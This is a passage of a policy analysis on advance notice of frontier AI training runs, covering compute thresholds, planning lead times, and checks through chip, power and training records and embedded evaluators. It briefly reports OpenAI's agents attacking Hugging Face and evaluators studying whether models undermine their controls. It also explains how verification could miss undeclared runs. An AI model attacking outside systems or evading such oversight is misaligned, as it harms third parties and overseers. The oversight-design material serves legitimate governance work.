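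It isn't obvious which way a threshold should move over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since smaller runs can then produce more capable models. But they also let many more companies and laboratories train such models, and regulators may not want to burden them. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should rise if experience shows that models just above it are harmless. A government that wants early warning of unprecedented models would raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, whereas one that worries about a fixed level of danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would lower it as methods improve.

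### What counts as one run

A threshold also needs a rule about which operations to add together. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argued in 2024 that later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also argued that if later stages counted, a developer would have to recalculate the total after every small adjustment. Reinforcement learning has since become more important, which weakens the first argument. The EU and the FRONTIER Act count the later stages too.

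A cumulative count is more complete but makes it harder to time the notice. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25 four months later. The total passes 10^26 only during reinforcement learning. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it can give notice before pretraining. If it decides to add reinforcement learning only after seeing the results of pretraining, the earliest it can give notice is between the two stages. ARI's blueprint covers training "intended to use" 10^26 operations, which at least makes the requirement depend on the developer's plan rather than the running total.

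Developers also build on models they already have. If a company takes an old model that cost 8 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26 only if the old computation counts. Counting it makes sense if the purpose is to find capable models, because the new model keeps what the old one learned. But then even a trivial update to a very large model would require a notice, unless the rule also set a minimum amount of new computation.

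Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a more difficult case because the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less computation. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. Counting all of the large model's training computation toward the small model's total would bring in almost every distilled model, while ignoring it would leave out some that are nearly as capable as models the rule does cover. A notice might instead state which larger model's outputs the developer will use.

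Advance notice of training runs can't cover the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computation. Hooker argues that this computation can change a model's risks dramatically without appearing in the training total. It has no start date that a notice could precede, and the developer can increase it at any time after the run. A government that wanted to know about it would need a separate report on how the company uses its models.

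Where training takes place matters less. A developer may spread one run over several data centres, or train several specialist models and merge them as the K2-Horizon team did. A rule can still treat the work as one run if the developer planned it as one project. If the threshold applied separately to each site or each parameter file, every piece of the project might be too small to report.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

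Some of these problems would ease if the threshold moved automatically. It could, for example, cover every run within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps rising each year. Hooker proposes a similar cut-off, set at a percentile of the models released each year and combined with an index of several performance measures. Regulators could apply the percentile before training by using the previous year's figures, but they could apply the index only if developers forecast their models' scores.

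A moving threshold has two other drawbacks. First, companies would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret. The regulator could publish a rounded limit every few months, but even that would reveal something about the largest run. Second, one enormous run would raise the threshold and exempt runs that would have needed a notice the week before, even though they were no safer.

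Spending is easier to know in advance. Under ARI's blueprint, a company qualifies only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training over the past year. Heim and Koessler estimate that a single run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $70 million in 2024, so almost any company that did one and some further training would have qualified. But they also cite evidence that computation per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. If that trend held, the same run would cost about $35 million by late 2026, and a company could do one and still spend well under $100 million in a year. The spending condition will therefore exempt more companies over time.

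Spending could also be the only trigger, which would cover companies that do their most important work in many smaller runs. But a spending trigger identifies companies rather than runs, so the rule would still have to specify which runs to report, presumably with a much lower compute threshold. Otherwise, officials would receive notices about thousands of small experiments.

Forecast capability is closer to what governments care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants federal experts to write a definition of frontier models based on capabilities, and ARI would eventually switch to one. Before training, though, a developer could apply such a definition only to a forecast, and Heim and Koessler considered these forecasts still highly unreliable in 2024 because forecasters disagreed so much. Two companies with the same plan could disagree in good faith about whether they had to file, and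 the one that expected less of its model would not have to. "Effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP for improvements in method, is also hard to use before training, because a developer can measure it properly only once it has a model whose performance it can compare with an older one. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now.

A newer idea is to look at how much of the research AI itself is doing. In October 2026, ARI proposed requiring major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in model development while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shaped the government's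 relationship with developers.

ARI had set out detailed terms for such a scheme in its August blueprint. Companies would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change, much as listed companies report to investors. The reports would give the share of computing devoted to autonomous AI work in each category of research and the share of the results that people check. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other danger, because human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and because the evidence on whether AI can improve itself rapidly is now hidden inside companies.

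A report of a material change comes after the change, so it isn't advance notice of a run. The August blueprint also still uses computation and spending to decide which companies must file, so it would not cover a company that made a large advance with small runs because its AI had found much better methods. A rule could turn the idea into a trigger by requiring notice of every sizeable run once autonomous AI used more than, say, 30% of a company's research computing. That would cover the companies for which FLOP is the worst guide. But the measure is untested, and a high share might mean only that AI agents were cleaning data. Officials would need expertise to recognise such cases. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help prepare the government for automated research.

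### One plan under each trigger

Suppose a mid-sized company, smaller than the developer in the earlier examples, plans to spend $600 million on research and training this year. On 1 March it will begin pretraining a large model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and in June it will add 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. In August it will distil the result into a small model, using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. AI agents working autonomously use 40% of its research computing. Its forecasters disagree about whether the large model will match the best public models at finding software flaws.

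The moving threshold also needs a figure for the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning take Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023. If the largest run grew fourfold each year from there, it would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The example uses this extrapolated figure to set a limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Trigger | Notice for the large model? | Notice for the small model? |
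|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Yes, before 1 March | Only if the large model's computation counts |
| 10^26 FLOP, pretraining only | No | No |
| 10^26 FLOP, all stages | Yes; before 1 March if the company has already planned the reinforcement learning | Only if the large model's computation counts |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | No | No |
| Spending above $100 million a year, for every run above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, before 1 March | Yes, before August |
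| Forecast to equal the best public models at finding software flaws | Depends on whose forecast the company adopts | Depends on the forecast for the large model and on how much ability survives distillation |
| AI agents use over 30% of research computing, for every run above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, before 1 March | Yes, before August |

Under the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the large model needs a notice only if reinforcement learning counts. The triggers based on spending and AI research cover both models, but mainly because their minimum is only 10^24 FLOP. A 10^24 threshold alone would also cover both, along with runs at many companies that spend far less.

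How low the threshold should be depends on what happens after the notice. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. If the developer only has to send a short report, 10^25 FLOP counted over every planned stage seems the better choice, with a lower minimum for companies that spend heavily or have automated much of their research. A compulsory month-long wait would burden this company far more than a report, and would be much harder to justify for the small model in August than for the largest runs in the industry.

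## How far ahead developers know what they will train

Developers can give notice only once they have something definite to report, and they settle their plans in stages. They commit to power and buildings years ahead and to chips some months ahead, but may fix the size of a particular model only weeks before training it. Outsiders know a fair amount about the early decisions because these involve suppliers, lenders and building permits. Developers make the later decisions internally, and the public evidence about them comes mostly from talks, interviews and social media posts.

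### Power, buildings and chips

Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait for computing capacity. The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
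| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Developers can rent chips quickly only at a small scale. Google Cloud accepts some reservations with only six hours to three days' notice, but customers can usually get only hundreds or low thousands of chips this way. That is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year of negotiation and delivery. Meta, for instance, needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster.

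The largest runs may need a new building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that big American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, enough power for about a million US homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI assumes that once the roof is on, fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the machines takes another 150 days. One exception is Colossus 1, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

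Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but that the average wait for power is four years. AI developers often avoid part of that wait by generating their own electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

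Construction schedules also slip, though people disagree about how often. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a satellite analysis by the firm SynMax, which expected major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others to miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported another firm's finding that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that those 11 gigawatts were mostly speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a three-month delay at a site where a leading developer plans to train. If a run depends on a new site, a start date given a year ahead could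 easily be wrong by three months.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that a developer can commit to computing capacity years ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version filed on 2 November 2026 put future purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about half before the end of 2030. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the contracts, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, are for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

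Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion, is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either side can cancel one deal with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). But Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), so it has good reason to forecast how much computing it will need. It doesn't have to decide years ahead what to train, because a developer can use many of the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a model. Forlini describes in-house software that Anthropic uses to distribute its work among cloud providers and types of chip.

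### From a cluster to a run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a talk by OpenAI staff, quotes a team member as saying that the project began "basically two years ago", when they "kind of knew" a big new cluster was coming. They wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Before the main run, they did "a number of very large de-risking runs", as quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, to check that new methods worked at scale. Even after the main run began, the team could not say when it would end. Training was much slower than predicted at first, and the estimated time on the status tracker fell from about two years to something more manageable as engineers fixed the problems.

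De-risking runs complicate a notice scheme because a large one could itself exceed a compute threshold. They also help explain why final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the cost of those final runs for models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, and it left out de-risking runs.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total research spending from stock exchange filings. They converted each released model's estimated FLOP into chip-hours and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. They matched spending to models released a quarter later, since companies pay for computing months before a release. The share of MiniMax's research spending that went to training released models depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that model's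 family lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the shares for the other two companies.

Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and the OpenAI figure is two years old. But the estimates allow a rough guess about Anthropic. According to Kahn, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic divided this spending roughly as OpenAI did, less than $1 billion went to final training runs, and an official who knew only the total could not tell when any of those runs began.

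There seems to be no public data on when developers make their final decisions about a training run. Developers such as Meta and the K2-Horizon team base their plans on trials with small models, so a reasonable guess is that developers settle the model's size and data mix in the last weeks or months before training, and the remaining settings, such as how much each step changes the parameters, in the last days.

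### How long a run lasts

A longer training run gives the recipient of a notice more time to act on it after training has started. Epoch AI studied 38 language models, each among the five largest when it came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

This growth should eventually stop, because a developer that starts early commits itself to older methods and hardware. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g per year, and the developer must finish by a fixed date. If it trains for the last L years before that date, the useful work it gets done is proportional to

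L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the reduction from using the less advanced methods and hardware available L years before the deadline. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, so the best training length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

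On the current trend, frontier runs would reach nine months around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating back from May 2027, with run length growing 1.4-fold a year, gives about seven and a half months for a frontier run at the end of 2026. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of the underlying model, found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but that the data did not support its account of how researchers behave. Nine months is therefore a plausible upper limit but a poor prediction for any particular run, which may be much shorter.

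Epoch AI also believes that, with some engineering effort, a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. The developer could then finish early, or train on more data and exceed the total stated in its notice.

### Plans that changed

Musk's Grok 5 is the best public example of an unstable plan. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Musk said in November 2025 that the model would have 6 trillion parameters, and his company planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April he said the Colossus II cluster was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he said the training data would include everything SpaceX had produced in 25 years. By early December Grok 5 was still not out, and Musk said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting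 the training software. A notice based on the first announcement would have had the wrong release date and possibly the wrong size. However, Musk's public remarks may be more optimistic than what his company would put in a legal filing.

Model names can also change before release. OpenAI's project Orion came out as GPT-4.5. Rumours about Orion had circulated while people were waiting for GPT-5, according to the summary site Summify, and on release day the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked OpenAI's chief research officer why the model wasn't GPT-5. The eventual GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased computation about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI. A notice should therefore give each run a reference number, because a product name may change and reveals little about size.

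A developer can also be wrong about where it will train. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips, and rented the site to Anthropic instead (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The builder Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Start dates also move, as they did when Anthropic postponed pretraining. Restarts are harder to find because a developer can abandon a failed run without telling anyone. These cases are anecdotes, and several concern one company, so they show that plans change but not how often.

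### One notice at three dates

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier examples will begin pretraining on 1 March with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what it could truthfully have reported 12 months, three months and two weeks earlier. The numbers are made up, but the order in which they become firm is based on the evidence above.

| Field | 12 months before | 3 months before (1 December) | 2 weeks before (15 February) |
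|---|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | Range: 80,000 to 120,000 chips at a site under construction | Known: 100,000 chips | Known |
| Start date | Range: January to June | Range: mid-February to April | Known: 1 March, if the last tests go well |
| Pretraining computation | Range: 1.2 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP | Range: 2.4 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Known: 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Length of pretraining | Range: 60 to 150 days | Range: 80 to 100 days | Range: 83 to 99 days |
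| Model size | Unknown | Range: 0.8 to 1.3 trillion active parameters | Known: 1 trillion |
| Data | Unknown | Range: main sources chosen, amounts open | Known: 50 trillion tokens, though the mix may change |
| Final settings | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Post-training | Unknown | Range: likely methods, amount open | Range: 0.3 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Security at the site | Range: a plan, not yet in place | Known | Known |
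| The model's abilities | Unknown | Unknown, apart from forecasts | Unknown, apart from forecasts |

The first two estimates of computation use the hardware formula. A year ahead, the developer expects 30% to 45% utilisation from chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying all the low figures gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the high ones give 7 × 10^26 FLOP. By December, the developer has the chips and has narrowed utilisation to between 35% and 42%. By 15 February, it has chosen the number of parameters and tokens, so it can calculate the total as 6ND, and only the speed is uncertain.

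Repeated filing suits plans that become definite gradually. The six-month window in the American draft rule would have missed the first version of this plan, but the developer would have listed the run on 15 October, with details between those in the first two columns, and again on 15 January, when most figures were nearly final.

Under the EU's two-week rule, the developer could send the last and fullest version, but most of its fields would be optional. For a run this large, even the lowest estimate a year ahead is 12 times the European threshold, so a strict official might say that the developer already knew it would cross the threshold. The developer could reply that it had reserved a cluster but had not yet decided on a model.

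An early notice that gives ranges, followed by a correction two weeks before the run starts, would be more useful than either alone. But the developer must be able to write "unknown" without penalty. Otherwise it would have a reason to put off formally recording its decision, or to give precise figures that it didn't believe.

### Whether planning horizons are shrinking

Developers may soon plan runs much faster. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI can design and run the small experiments more quickly, a developer could go from first tests to a final plan in less time, which would shorten the times in the middle of the table most. But no one has published a data series on how long planning takes, so the claim that planning time is already shrinking rests on inference.

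Post-training is also becoming harder to divide into separate projects. In May 2026 Musk said that a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished initial training and was undergoing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It became the basis of Grok 4.5. In mid-July he said that a successor with 2 trillion parameters would finish initial training the following week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). He also promised a new model every month, according to the headline of 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？*. This is anecdotal evidence from one executive. But if other developers work the same way, many new versions will come from further training of an existing model, and a notice given before pretraining will contain little information about them.

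Developers can also shorten the wait for chips by paying more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Some of that capacity may have served customers rather than trained models, but a developer with enough cash can evidently expand its plans at short notice.

The main reply is that construction stays slow even if AI speeds up research. Epoch AI expects lead times to lengthen as clusters grow, and calls the idea that robots or AI-designed projects could shorten them "very speculative". A developer that wants to train on ten times as many chips as anyone has today must still arrange the buildings and power, probably more than a year ahead.

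This reply is convincing about how large a run could be, but less so about when a run will start. Epoch AI predicted that long lead times would slow the growth of computing, but it later found that the capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also estimated in late 2025 that the largest run two years later would need the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Microsoft's Fairwater site alone would eventually have about twice that. A developer with that much capacity could start a very large run without building anything. In the example, faster planning would barely change the year-ahead notice, but the developer might not be able to write the December version until February.

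## Checking a declared plan against chips, power and records

A company that files a notice could get its plan wrong or leave out a run. The recipient can check the filing, because a large run needs chips, buildings and electricity, and other people know about all of these. The compute plan is the part of the filing that outsiders can check best. In it, the developer states which chips the run will use, at which sites and for how long.

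### From a list of chips to an upper limit

The invented developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP starting on 1 March. The check begins with a list of every chip the company owns or rents, which in this case is the same 100,000 chips as before, with a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. Assuming 40% utilisation, the checker calculates that the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and to finish the declared run in about 87, around 27 May. If the company had said it would finish by the middle of April, the plan would be impossible on those chips, and the recipient could ask which number was wrong. The checker can do all of this before the run starts. Afterwards, the checker compares the plan with records. The run should take about 208 million chip-hours, and that figure should roughly agree with the cloud bill, the electricity meter and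 the developer's own logs.

The same arithmetic can sometimes rule out a second, undeclared run. In the 90 days from 1 March, the cluster could do about 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves 1.1 × 10^25 after the declared run. The company therefore could not have done another run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips, though it could just have done one above the European threshold of 10^25.

That conclusion depends on the utilisation figure. If the cluster ran at more than about 51% of its peak, the remainder would exceed 10^26. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B, so 51% would be high, but a checker who wants to be certain has to assume the highest utilisation anyone could plausibly achieve. Many chips also run about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers. A checker who doesn't know which number format the developer used has to assume the cluster could have done about twice as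 much computation, and so can't rule out a second large run.

The limit also applies only to chips on the list. If the list omits 5,000 chips, those chips, running at the same speed, would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 58 days to reach 10^25. A lower threshold therefore requires a more complete list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a design for monitoring large training runs, argues more generally that the unmonitored chips determine the smallest run inspectors can reliably detect.

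For the biggest companies, the upper limit is too high to be much use. A developer with a million of these chips could do 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. It may be using most of them to answer customers' questions, but a checker can't confirm that from the list alone. The calculation is most informative about companies whose whole stock of chips is only just large enough for a notifiable run. For companies with more chips, the checker needs to know how they used them.

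Even a perfect count would not reveal a training run's purpose. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. A recipient who confirms that a run will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP still does not know whether the developer is teaching the model to write software or to attack it.

### Evidence from outside the developer

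Several kinds of record could support the check, and they become useful at different times.

| Evidence | Before the run | During or after it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registries | Which companies could do a run of this size | Little, unless someone also records who uses the chips | Sellers have sales records; a complete registry is a proposal |
| Cloud providers' customer records | The customer, the number of chips and the dates booked | Chip-hours used | Providers keep billing records; routine reports to a government are a proposal |
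| Satellite images and power data | How large a site is and whether it is ready | How hard the site is working | Analysts already estimate capacity from outside |
| Workload classification | Nothing | Whether the work resembles training | Unproven as a check on the largest clusters |
| Signed training records | At most, a sealed copy of the plan | Which computation produced the model | A design, with tests on small models |

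Chip sales give the earliest signal. Shavit wants the countries that produce advanced chips to track each one, so that no company can build up a large stock and report only part of it. He acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate them. A registry of owners would also not show who is using the chips. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 cluster but rents it to Anthropic, so the registry would attribute a large amount of computing to the wrong developer.

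Cloud providers could supply the missing information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that they should keep records for regulators, verify their customers' identities, and add up the computation each customer uses. Providers already have much of this information for billing. A booking made before the run, for 100,000 chips from 1 March to the end of May, would match the invented developer's notice well, though the chips could equally be for serving customers.

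Booking records are also incomplete. Anthropic divides its work among several cloud providers, so none of them can see the total. Only a body that received records from all of them could add it up. When a developer runs its own data centres, as Google does, the developer itself keeps the records.

Satellite images and power data are most useful for checking those companies, because an outsider can collect some of this evidence without the developer's help. Epoch AI and SynMax already track the construction of large sites, mainly to estimate when they will open. A site's power use gives a rough count of the chips running. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the invented cluster would draw 140 megawatts when busy. An analyst who knew that total, but knew only that each chip draws between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, would estimate 88,000 to 117,000 busy chips.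 That estimate is precise enough to detect a cluster twice as large as the notice declared, but not one 10% larger.

Patterns in power use may help an analyst work out what the chips are doing, though a power meter doesn't show this directly. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange their adjustments to the model, which produces regular network traffic and sometimes regular swings in power. When a company runs a model for customers, small groups of chips handle separate requests, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. Workload classification is the attempt to distinguish training from other work by such patterns. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud providers could do this without reading a customer's code or data.

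Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because generating an attempt is the same kind of work as answering a customer. In the earlier example with four attempts for each one used in training, generation takes 57% of the computation. A classifier could therefore label more than half of a reinforcement learning run as ordinary use. It would probably work best on pretraining, which is also the stage whose size developers can predict most accurately.

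### Records that a developer could not easily rewrite

Shavit's own proposal goes beyond counting chips by having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. Special hardware would verify the software that makes the snapshots, so the owner could not simply replace it. The developer would keep a full transcript of the run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector who later examined a chip would ask the developer for the transcript that matched the snapshot.

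To test the transcript, the inspector and the developer would repeat parts of the training. They would take one checkpoint, apply the recorded data and settings, and see whether they arrived at the next. If the developer had saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals, repeating ten of the stretches between them would take 1% of the run's compute. For a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that would still occupy the whole cluster for nearly a day. The inspector would not have to see the developer's secrets, because the two sides could exchange hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying file.

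Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors examined n chips at random, the chance that they would miss the run is

(1 − f)^n

To do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the hypothetical developer would have to use about 32% of its chips full time. Inspectors who sampled ten chips would miss the run about 2% of the time. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3.2% of the chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 92 to have a 95% chance of finding it. These are small samples for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but the calculations assume a complete list of chips and trustworthy snapshots.

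Shavit calls his work a high-level design that depends on solving open problems. Researchers have made progress on some of them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways of checking a training transcript and caught many kinds of false record, including every attack known from earlier research. They used models far smaller than today's largest and tested only the transcript, not the chips or the supply chain.

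*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks for the harder case in which governments don't trust each other. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The attached devices could monitor network traffic or measure physical signals such as power, and inspectors could also re-run part of the work. The layers are largely independent, so if one fails, the others may still work. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of this technology, and the paper lists the research needed before governments could rely on it.

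Almost all of this evidence concerns runs that have started. Signed records would support advance notice mainly by making a false notice riskier, because the developer would know that an inspector might later compare the notice with the transcript. The developer could also file a hash of its detailed plan with the notice. The recipient could not read the plan from the hash, but could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the plan.

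### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside a developer can look at the plan itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September that Anthropic, which he runs, would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

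A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, began to receive such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training as examples of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish. The company therefore lets evaluators see sensitive information and publish their conclusions about the risks. An official checking whether a compute plan was accurate could in principle rely on METR's assessment without receiving the plan.

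In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust, though METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered. A government recipient would probably need a less redacted version, because conclusions are hard to compare with chip or power records without the evidence behind them.

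OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run.

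The third organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, partly to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Transluce has the smallest role. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on OpenAI's internal tests of alignment after pretraining. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

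The published terms don't appear to require either company to show evaluators its plans for future training runs. At OpenAI, evaluators work on models, tests and runs that already exist. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough that its staff might well see a plan and could then check, for example, whether the company had delayed pretraining. But access doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell the evaluators when a run is coming, and there seems to be no arrangement for them to pass a training schedule to a government.

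Evaluators could have a wider role. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a report led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models. An appendix lists other uses, including checking whether a developer keeps to future limits on training compute. Evaluators would need access to the developer's internal systems, records and technical staff to check this, because such limits could depend on details of the model's design and training.

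They have little experience so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. In the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. The investigators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which is the kind of evidence needed to check a compute plan.

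Charnock and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by a particular event, and note that evaluators may depend on the developer to tell them about it. The start of a training run would be such an event. Unless evaluators have continuous access to the system that assigns chips to jobs, they need advance notice of a run before they can check the notice given to others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on advanced AI, which suggests that Amodei may want to make their role compulsory. Such a law could require evaluators to confirm each compute plan and alert the recipient if it changed.

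### The nuclear rule on early design information

Nuclear inspectors have already had to decide how early a notice should arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and it needs to know a plant's design to plan inspections. Under a 1976 rule known as Code 3.1, a country had to provide design information at least 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new plant. It could therefore build almost the whole plant before telling the IAEA.

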